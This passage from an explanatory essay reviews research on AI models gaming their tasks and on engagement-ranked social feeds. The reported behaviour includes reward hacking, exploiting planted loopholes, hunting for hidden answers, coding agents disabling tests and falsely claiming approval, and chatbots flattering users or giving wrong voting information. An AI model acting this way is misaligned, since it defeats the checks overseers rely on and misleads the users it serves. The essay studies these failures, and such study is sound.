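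The rate rose by an average of 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others. This is what one would expect if models pick up the habit on programming problems and carry it, more weakly, into other work, but it does not prove that this happened. The earlier models could not make enough progress in some of the harder settings to game them, so part of the increase may come from greater ability. The researchers also had no access to the commercial models' training, so they could not tell how much of the behaviour came from specific exploits that training had rewarded and how much came from the general style of reasoning that such training produces.

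All six models that the researchers could test at different levels of reasoning effort gamed the tasks more often at high effort than at low effort, although the difference was within the margin of error for three of them.

The researchers then tried two remedies. In the settings with an impossible task, they told the model that it could skip anything it could not solve. In data entry this brought the rate below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which fell to 7%, but it worked less well in programming. They also tried naming the exploit in the prompt and forbidding it. This lowered the rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Invalid sales almost disappeared, but the programming rates fell much less. The researchers expect such bans to work less well in practice, because a company cannot list every exploit in advance.

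Vaguer requests may achieve very little. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried several wordings in 2025, and Rogero reproduces the results. The rate of gaming was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with a request not to cheat, 70% with a request not to "reward hack", and 95% with a request to use only the methods that the task's designer probably intended. These round figures probably come from only about 20 attempts per wording, so the differences may be noise, but none of the requests came close to eliminating the gaming.

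### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all the commercial models in the eight-setting study, but their successors show the same behaviour. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games and used software to record whether a model exploited one. Across 12 models, the average rate was 17.2%, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The software counts any reading of a hidden solution file as a hack, so these rates may include cases where a model was only looking around. In further experiments with some of these models, rates were generally higher in harder games, and an explicit ban reduced hacking but did not end it. Over a series of games, a model that had exploited a loophole once almost always did so again.

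The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same problem in tests of hacking skill, where rules limit which systems a model may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview, sometimes tried to go outside the task's scope or break its rules, though no prompt had encouraged this. More capable models did not generally cheat more often, and AISI suspects that the details of each model's training matter more. Rogero also describes the evidence on capability as mixed, since some studies find more gaming in stronger models while *SpecBench* found less.

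The behaviour has also made it harder to find out what models can do. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR tried to estimate the length of the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete. The estimates ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated, and METR does not trust any of them.

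*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, November 2026) tested eight coding models from the DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, MiMo and MiniMax families. The 20 tasks were difficult changes to Linux and two other large open-source projects. Programmers had already made these changes in the real projects, so a finished answer to each task existed. Gui removed the answers from the test machine, cut off the internet and ran each model three times per task. Nearly every model still searched for an existing answer, typically after an honest attempt had stalled, and some widened their search each time they found nothing. Two of the easier tasks prompted no such searches.

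Gui used Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline and did not test any GPT or Qwen models. Opus 4.8 behaved almost perfectly, and its only flagged action was inspecting installed software during a task that arguably required it. But *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's audit at the coding company Cursor, found that the same model at its "Max" setting had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes on a popular benchmark. In that audit, the answers were available through the web or the project's history, and the model's score dropped sharply once Cursor closed off both. The two results may be compatible if Opus 4.8 uses answers that are easy to find but does not search hard for others.

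It is also debatable whether looking up a fix is always misconduct. A customer with a broken program might be happy to get the standard repair, but looking it up defeats the purpose of a test of whether the model can work out the repair alone. Gui thinks the models learned to search during training, in tasks whose designers had accidentally left the answers accessible. The Qwen team's figures make this plausible, but Gui could not inspect the training of the models in the study.

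### The reply that it did what it was rewarded for

A defender of the programmed-behaviour view might accept all these findings and say that the systems did exactly what people rewarded them for. People chose the points in CoastRunners and wrote the faulty tests. On this view, a reward is an instruction in numerical form, and the results are no more mysterious than Wiener's bottle factory producing too many bottles because somebody asked for maximum output.

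This is right about the cause and the remedy. The boat circled because circling earned points, and the way to stop it is to change what earns points. Blaming the boat would be absurd. Developers today may not foresee a particular exploit, but they know that exploits of this kind are likely. According to NIST, the American standards agency, they already describe their efforts to detect and prevent reward hacking when they train models on coding tasks.

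The reply is weaker as an account of what people told the system to do. A reward is a score given after an attempt, and it does not specify how to earn points. OpenAI's researchers gave points for hitting targets and hoped the system would race. If that counts as an instruction to drive in circles, then people can give instructions they never thought of and would have refused to give.

The reply also fits poorly with behaviour that appears where nobody rewarded it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often. OpenAI found that a reward meant to encourage an optional personality, "Nerdy", tended to favour answers that mentioned creatures. It had applied this reward only in training with the Nerdy prompt, but as the mentions increased there, they increased by nearly the same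 proportion in samples without the prompt. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI never released with the Nerdy personality, mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI thinks that some of the affected answers ended up in the training data for later models. The reward explains where the habit started, but nobody had rewarded it in the conversations where users later saw it. Habits that begin when a model games its training can be much worse, and Rogero cites research in which they extended to deception and sabotage.

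The defender can fairly object that many test prompts come close to asking for the bad behaviour. In the data-entry setting, the model is told that only a loose check will follow, and in the sales setting it has a quota to meet. A model that fakes an answer could be carrying out what it takes to be an implied request for a high score. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues concede that some of their settings may be ambiguous, but note that in most of them at least one model had a low rate of bad behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao deliberately left the goal out of their prompts, and when they told one model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from about −9 to 22. Another model scored 48 without that instruction, so unclear instructions were only part of the problem.

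Ambiguity cannot explain the cases in which the prompt named the exploit and forbade it. There the user's words and the model's behaviour were in direct conflict, which puts these cases in the same grade as the chatbot that promises refunds against its company's orders. Nor does the conflict always come from a failure to understand. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited a task and yet, when asked, could state that users would not want this. (In AISI's later tests, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, so this is not universal.)

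The person who typed the prompt certainly thought it was an instruction, and nobody outside the developer ever sees the reward. If the defender still insists that the reward, not the prompt, was the real instruction, the view amounts only to the causal reading, which is also true of a leaking boiler.

### Does it happen outside tests?

The most sceptical assessment comes from *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026). It reviews 19 studies on eight properties that could make AI hard to control, including reward hacking. Three of the team rated each study on whether it measured the right thing, covered it fully and would generalise to real use. They judged reward hacking "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality and direction of the evidence and does not mean that reward hacking is unlikely.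 None of the eight properties received a stronger positive rating.

Uuk and colleagues' verdict on reward hacking rests on only two studies. In one, reasoning models gamed a chess task, but the reviewers had doubts about the prompts. In the other, researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to exploit. In fewer than 1% of later attempts, the models rewrote the code that calculated their reward, though nobody had trained them to do that. Further training against such behaviour did not eliminate it. The reviewers accept that models can behave like this, but doubt whether the studies show how readily it would happen without special prompts or purpose-built training.

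The reviewers stopped searching for studies in August 2025, so they did not assess the eight-setting study, the planted-loophole study or the November study of coding models. These cover many more models and tasks, and they make it very hard to argue that specification gaming is a quirk of one prompt or one developer. They are weaker evidence about whether it happens under natural conditions. The researchers built opportunities to cheat into the first two. Gui instead removed the answers, but chose tasks hard enough to provoke a search for them and ran the models on an isolated test machine. Nobody was hurt in any of these tests, so none is a clear counterexample to the programmed-behaviour view.

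Some evidence does come from ordinary use. The goblins appeared in a product with hundreds of millions of users, and nobody had set a trap for the model. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organisation Transluce, bears more directly on harm. Transluce examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software, looking for agents that misrepresented their success or weakened the checks on their work. These behaviours overlap with specification gaming but are not the same, since an agent can exaggerate its success without exploiting any measure. Transluce found severe cases of each behaviour in around 2% of sessions. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work, and others disabled tests after reasoning that they should not. If that rate is typical, a firm that runs 1,000 sessions a week can expect about 20 severe cases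 of each kind.

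## Recommendation systems built to hold attention

A recommendation system selects the posts, videos or products to show each user. Most large social networks use one to arrange their feeds, and social networks were using such trained systems long before coding agents existed. Feeds are a good case for studying harm that nobody ordered, because they reach billions of people and leaked Facebook documents record what the company's staff learned about the effects, and when.

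### How a feed ranker works

Engineers call the part of the system that puts posts in order the ranker. Mosseri (2018), in *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat*, described Facebook's as an inventory of posts, signals about them, predictions and a score. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code for its own ranker, which works in a similar way:

1. The system collects candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and others come from strangers whose posts resemble what the user has engaged with before. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, put the number at about 1,500 each time a user loaded the feed in 2023.
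2. A trained network estimates how likely the user is to react to each candidate in various ways. X (2026) lists 15 reactions, including liking a post, replying to it, lingering on it and reporting it.
3. The system multiplies each probability by a point value and adds up the results.
4. It sorts the candidates by score and shows the highest first, with some adjustments so that one author does not fill the screen.
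5. Whatever the user then does goes into the record from which the network makes its next predictions.

The third step is a short formula:

score = sum of (point value of a reaction × probability of that reaction)

Engineers usually call the point values "weights" too, but people choose them by hand, whereas training sets the weights inside the network that makes the predictions.

Suppose a like is worth 1 point and a comment 30, and the ranking system has two posts to order. One is a photograph of a neighbour's garden. The other says that people who let their dogs off the lead don't deserve to own dogs.

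| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 0.20 | 0.005 | 1 × 0.20 + 30 × 0.005 = 0.35 |
| Dogs | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1 × 0.05 + 30 × 0.03 = 0.95 |

The post about dogs ranks first, although the user is four times as likely to like the garden post and will almost certainly not comment on either. The order depends on how many points a comment is worth. At 6 points the two posts tie at 0.23, and below that the garden post ranks first. Whoever chose 30 presumably thought that a comment takes more effort than a like and so is a stronger signal about a post. They didn't need any opinion about dogs, and the formula scores friendly and furious comments the same.

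The ratio in the example is realistic. In the code that X released in 2023, a reply was worth 13.5 and a like 0.5, or 27 to 1. Li and Gao note that X cut the reply to 5 in the values it published in August 2026. Real rankers also include some protection against posts that people hate. X gives negative values to blocks, mutes and reports. Meta, which owns Facebook, surveys people about whether a post was "worth your time" and combines the answers with more than 100 prediction models, so its ranking doesn't depend only on comments.

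### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would favour posts that lead people to talk to each other. *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) gave the examples of a friend seeking advice and a friend asking for travel recommendations. Mosseri also promised to keep demoting "engagement-bait", posts that goad people into commenting, so the company had thought about abuse. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that the change would be good for users' well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on the site. Fortune (2018) reported that the time they spent there fell by roughly 5%.

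Facebook made this change for a commercial reason, giving up some attention in the short run in the hope of keeping its users for longer. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found this reason in internal documents and reported it in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, for *The Wall Street Journal*. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. The change slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people who used Facebook each day.

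Facebook measured the success of the change by giving 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, with multipliers for how well the people knew each other. The ranker used similar values. It counted an emoji reaction as five likes and a reply as up to 30, according to the *Washington Post* investigation *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021).

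Facebook used comments as a proxy for meaningful conversation, but people also comment when they are annoyed. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. A BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a commercial interest, since the ranking change had cut BuzzFeed's traffic, but Facebook's own researchers were hearing much the same from politicians. In April 2019 they reported an estimate by one Polish party's social media team that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told them that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Parties may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own behaviour, but the accounts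 came from several countries, and the ranking did give parties an incentive to be negative.

These parties were gaming Facebook's measure. Both they and the ranker adapted to the point values, which changed what was posted as well as the order of the posts.

The best-documented part of the story is about the "angry" emoji, one of five reactions that Facebook had added alongside the like. Merrill and Oremus use internal documents to trace its value.

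| Date | Value of an angry reaction, in likes | What staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | An employee suspected that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait |
| 2018 | 4 | Facebook cut the value of all emoji reactions equally |
| 2019 | 4 | Data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and managers turned down proposals to cut the value |
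| 2020 | 1.5 | Research found that users disliked receiving angry reactions |
| September 2020 | 0 | Users began to see less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their level of activity did not change |

Facebook changed other values in September 2020 too, so the change to the angry emoji's value may not explain all of the improvement. The emoji was also a small part of the system, with 429 million clicks a week compared with 11 billion for "love", which had the same value for most of the period.

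Facebook gave anger the same five points as love, sadness and surprise. A defender of the programmed-behaviour view could still say that this case differs from a chatbot's because a person typed in the number, and *The Washington Post*'s headline about points for anger does sound like an instruction to make people angry. But Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You*, a hostile commentary on the *Post* article, argues that the engineers had to give the new emojis some value and picked a higher one because they seemed to express stronger feelings. On that reading, which the documents support for 2017, Facebook asked for strong reactions, and anger was among those it got.

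### Exposure to angry posts

Peretti's complaint leaves open whether the ranker promoted hostility or users had chosen to follow hostile people. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, designed a study to separate these explanations. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that the ranker would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts that the person followed. Participants then judged all the posts in random order.

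The posts the ranker chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. (A standard deviation measures how much posts normally differ from each other. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.) Among political posts alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Participants also said the ranker's posts made them feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17. They slightly preferred the ranker's selection overall, but they said they liked its political posts less than those in the chronological feed, even though they engaged with the ranker's political posts.

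One possible remedy is for platforms to ask people what they want. Milli and colleagues tried this by rebuilding each participant's feed from the posts that person had rated highest. Overall anger and hostility fell, but mainly because posts from the other side disappeared. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. They had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, so a platform with millions might do better.

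Comments do not always favour the worst material. Li and Gao compared posts on X from the 2024 election that had received the same total engagement. Of all the replies, reposts and quotes these posts drew, replies made up 46% on posts that linked to reliable sites and 33% on posts that linked to unreliable ones. People seem to have tended to argue about stories from reliable sites and repost those from unreliable ones. In a simulation of X's ranker, Li and Gao tried 2,083 combinations of point values and found that 74% of them widened the advantage of unreliable sources. Cutting the value of a reply, as X had done, made no significant difference. A different kind of rule, which held a post back unless it seemed likely to draw replies or quotes, reduced the unreliable sources' share of exposure by up to about 8%. The simulated users may not behave like real ones, but the result suggests that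 a company cannot count on fixing a ranker by adjusting its point values.

### Effects on people

A feed can be full of angry posts without doing its readers much damage, so the test for a counterexample requires evidence of harm as well as exposure. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) looked for effects on readers by changing real feeds. They recruited 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 election campaign, who installed a browser extension. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or contempt for democratic norms, which made up about 11% of what participants normally saw. After three days with no changes, the extension moved such posts lower in some participants' feeds and added them to others' for a week, while control groups kept their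 usual feeds.

The researchers asked participants to rate their warmth toward the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Compared with the control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer and people who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with roughly three years of change in American opinion. The extra hostile posts also raised people's ratings of anger and sadness by 4 to 5 points out of 100 while they were scrolling, but the researchers found no such effect in the survey afterwards.

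This is good evidence that hostile posts affect readers, at least for a week. It is weaker evidence about X's ranker, because the researchers did the ranking. They also found that hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts, though political posts got more than non-political ones. A ranker that raises engagement could therefore spread hostility by showing more political posts.

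In summer 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned X users to the ranked feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026), and 4,965 people completed the study. Those who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative in their policy priorities, by 0.11 standard deviations, and more sympathetic to the Kremlin over Ukraine, by 0.12. For instance, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of President Zelensky. One of the researchers told PsyPost that such effects are conventionally considered small but had emerged in only seven weeks. The ranked feed had no significant effect on hostility between parties or on users' well-being.

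People would disagree about whether the experiment found harm. Many would regard a move to the right as an improvement, and few would call it an injury. Still, people did not ask for this effect on their opinions, and Gauthier and colleagues do not claim that anyone at X planned it.

### The 2020 election studies

The best evidence against harm comes from experiments that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 American election and published in *Science* in 2023. In one of them, Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. These users saw different political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes and their hostility to the other party did not detectably change. Another experiment studied reshared posts, which Facebook's data scientists had blamed for spreading misinformation and toxicity, and also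 found no detectable effect on people's beliefs or opinions.

Critics think these results could mislead. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they moved people from the ranked feed to the chronological one, but they did find an effect when they moved people the other way. They suggest that the ranked feed leads users to follow new accounts, in this case mostly conservative activists, and that users still see those accounts' posts after the ranking is turned off. If so, turning a ranker off for a few weeks would be a poor way to measure the effect it had while it was on. They acknowledge that the minority who had chosen a chronological feed before the study may differ from other users, which could also explain the result.

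Milli and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that an experiment on individual users cannot detect how the ranker influences what everyone else writes. If a Polish party posts more attacks because attacks spread further, a volunteer with a chronological feed will see those attacks too.

The timing may also have mattered. Facebook had temporarily changed its ranking around the election, and *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. If the ranked feed in the studies was nicer than usual, a chronological feed had less harm to remove.

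These objections show only that the studies could have missed a change in attitudes caused by Facebook's ranker, not that one occurred. The newest large experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), tested five alternative rankers on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit. Four of the rankers were designed to reduce polarisation, and the researchers report less polarisation without a loss of engagement. That result is encouraging about remedies but less informative about past damage.

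There is strong evidence that rankers change what people see, and decent evidence that this can briefly alter moods and slightly alter some opinions. Findings on lasting hostility are mixed. None of these experiments tracked medical treatment or crime. They measured averages, which could hide serious harm to a small number of people, such as a parent who believes a false post about vaccines. For now, the evidence that feeds have unintended effects is convincing, but the evidence that those effects cause harm is weaker.

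### When a side effect becomes a choice

Nobody at Facebook seems to have wanted a nastier feed in January 2018. The extra hostility was not instructed, by the three grades that apply to the refund chatbot. One employee had suspected trouble over the emojis, but a colleague replied only "It's possible", and a company that size must receive many warnings, both correct and incorrect.

Counting an angry reaction as several likes may have been a mistake in 2017, but by the end of 2019 it was closer to a policy. An angry reaction was worth four likes in both January and December of that year, so the instruction had not changed. In between, however, the company's data scientists had confirmed what kinds of post the weighting was promoting, and managers had rejected a proposal to reduce it.

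The record is even clearer for a part of the formula that staff called "downstream MSI", short for meaningful social interactions. It gave a post extra points if people were likely to comment on it or share it as it was repeatedly reshared. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for posts about politics and health helped reduce the spread of false content, and Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed extending it to other subjects. According to her April memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff" with the company's measure of interactions.

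Facebook did act, starting with politics and health, where false posts can do the most damage. In 2021 it began to give less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts more generally. Its spokesman said that some of America's divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. One employee made a reasonable case for caution about the angry emoji, arguing that posts that provoke anger might be essential to protest movements against corrupt governments. Most companies accept some known side effects that they can't fully prevent, such as customers slipping on a supermarket's floors.

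A company that has measured a side effect, tested a remedy and set a limit on what it will give up for that remedy can no longer call the result an accident. It is also hard to say that the company instructed it. Zuckerberg did not ask for false posts, but by Stepanov's account he was prepared to tolerate some of them if removing them would reduce engagement too much. The delay in cutting the angry emoji's value seems to have gained the company very little, because users were just as active once the value was zero.

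How close this comes to intent depends on which outcome one considers. A company with nearly three billion users that has seen such test results can be practically certain that its formula will show false posts to someone who would not otherwise have seen them. It can be much less certain that those posts will harm a particular reader, or any reader, and it can cite the 2020 election studies in its defence. What companies knew about their products is now also a question for the courts, after a verdict and a settlement in 2026 over addictive design.

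## Chatbots that flatter, mislead or abuse

Unlike a feed, which can only rank what people have already posted, a chatbot composes its own text. Its developers use people's approval to shape what it writes, but approval is an imperfect proxy for a good answer because people sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them.

### How approval becomes a reward

Paid raters, or sometimes ordinary users, pick the better of two answers, and the second model that developers train on those choices is called the reward model. It gives each answer a single number, and developers want the difference between two numbers to predict which answer people would choose. The usual formula for this is the Bradley-Terry model:

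probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. A lead of 1 point raises it to 0.73, and a lead of 3 points to 0.95. The reward model learns much as the film-review classifier does, with the raters' choices as labels. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without the penalty, training may produce strange text that the reward model overrates.

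The formula has no term for truth. Suppose a user writes that antibiotics will cure his cold. One answer agrees with him, and another explains that antibiotics don't work on viruses. If 60% of raters prefer the first answer, the reward model learns to score it about 0.41 higher than the second, which is the natural logarithm of 0.6 ÷ 0.4.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what further training does with a gap like this. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In their idealised version, training multiplies the odds of each answer by e to the power of β times its score, where β represents how hard the developers push for reward against the penalty. For the antibiotics question, each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. If the chatbot agreed with the user 30% of the time before this training, and all answers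 of the same kind get the same score, the results are:

| β | Share of answers that agree with the user |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

Although 40% of raters preferred the correction, strong training almost eliminates it. If 60% had preferred it, a β of 5 would instead have reduced agreement with the user to about 5%. The effect of training therefore depends heavily on which answer people prefer when the user is wrong.

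### Do people prefer flattery?

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. The classic study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), tested five assistants that are now obsolete. When a user questioned its answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The study also analysed 15,000 of the comparisons between answers that developers use to train reward models. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater would choose. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

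The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive endorsement of a misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher in 45% of cases.

Shapira and colleagues ran a similar test on publicly available reward models. They took factual questions, added a hint that the user believed a wrong answer, and used the models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The correcting responses scored higher for the rest. When the researchers generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher and less common on the others, as their theory predicts.

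The best evidence against blaming the raters comes from researchers at Meta. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong or needs to hear an objection. They used a language model to grade answers in three datasets of human preferences.

| Collection | Who judged | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
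|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid raters imagining themselves as the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gaps are generally small, and they are often largest where the user is right. But when users made an invalid claim about morals or personal relationships, the gap in Chatbot Arena was 23.4 points in favour of agreement, while in Community Alignment it was 2.3 points against. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say that raters like flattery and chatbots learn it from them. That seems right, but a small preference for agreement may still be harmful if it holds for false claims too, because strong training can make it large.

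Developers increasingly use language models as judges in place of people, and asking a judge to reward empathy can be another way of introducing flattery unintentionally. The Meta researchers had a judge turn values such as supportiveness and empathy into grading criteria, then trained a small model on the resulting scores. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained on criteria that played down the same values. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect. Values picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

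### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become far too agreeable. OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, then gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

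The update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that flattery gets worse when the person who asks the question also judges the answer, because that person shares any misconception in the question. They have not tested this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons do let users judge the answers to their own questions.

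Besides flattering users, the new model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions "in ways that were not intended", as OpenAI acknowledged. Bloomberg reported, and *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats, that ChatGPT supplied affirmations celebrating hunger when someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them. The programmed-behaviour view could reasonably explain this case, since the user asked for the affirmations. It has more trouble explaining why users who merely described a bad idea received encouragement.

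The update did well in OpenAI's pre-release automated tests of maths, coding and general conversation. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, though staff had been discussing that risk for some time. A few expert testers felt the model was "slightly off". But the small number of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided to release it.

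The trial was poorly suited to finding the fault. Such trials at OpenAI measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things. The company had just trained the model on those clicks, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in the trial.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics are good.

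This case belongs in the "instructed against" grade. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and the company trains its models to apply it. Overruling the testers looks careless, but OpenAI did not tolerate the fault, because it quickly withdrew the update. The evidence of injury is weaker. OpenAI accepted that sycophantic conversations can cause distress, and families have since sued it over users' deaths, but its accounts of the update do not identify anyone harmed in those few days.

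### What flattery does to people

Experiments offer better evidence of effects on users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. Participants also discussed personal conflicts, in one experiment from their own lives, with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more critical one. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, possibly because its answers were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

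The same participants rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. The study measured intentions after a brief exchange, and some quarrels may not be worth mending. But a developer that tracks only ratings and return visits would count the sycophancy as an improvement and have a commercial reason to keep it.

Newer models still do this to some extent. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared how seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged people's conduct from their posts when acting as independent evaluators and when replying to the user. The replies tended to soften or withhold criticism. Some of that is ordinary tact, which most people would want, but it also means the user hears a kinder verdict than the model gives as an evaluator.

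Memory can make chatbots more prone to undue agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to invite such agreement. When they put a profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. A previous conversation with a different person also raised it, while a long piece of neutral text lowered it slightly. Developers don't add memory to make chatbots agree with falsehoods, so this effect began as "not instructed". Now that it has been measured, it would become "known and tolerated" if a developer found it in its own product and did nothing.

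### Wrong answers about voting

A chatbot can mislead people without flattering them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued that training and testing often reward guessing. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0. A model trained or selected on such tests will tend to answer confidently when it should admit that it doesn't know.

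Shortly before the American midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on chatbots' errors about the voting process, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The figures in the report come from a test commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, whose founder published them in a press release, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). The researchers put common questions from Google's search suggestions to seven AI services. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

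Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) cites an example from NPR's story in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared this interface with the website and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers.

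A separate test by ISD, a research organisation that studies disinformation, found fault with 29% of answers to general questions in English (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). More than half of those answers were only incomplete or unclear. ISD judged that 12% could seriously mislead someone.

None of the companies wanted voters to miss deadlines. OpenAI, for instance, announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that it would work with a partner to display reliable information about registration and polling places. Each wrong date is therefore "not instructed". But companies know that some of their chatbots' answers will be false and offer the service anyway, so "known and tolerated" describes the error rate better than it describes any single mistake. Neither test identifies a voter who lost a vote or traces the errors to training. Some errors could have come from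 outdated web pages that a chatbot found in a search.

NPR also tested whether five chatbots would recommend candidates. All five refused at first, but four produced lists after another prompt or two, often when the user gave the excuse of being in a hurry. The companies may not have wanted those lists, but the user did ask for them, so they are not evidence against the programmed-behaviour view.

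### Bing and Grok

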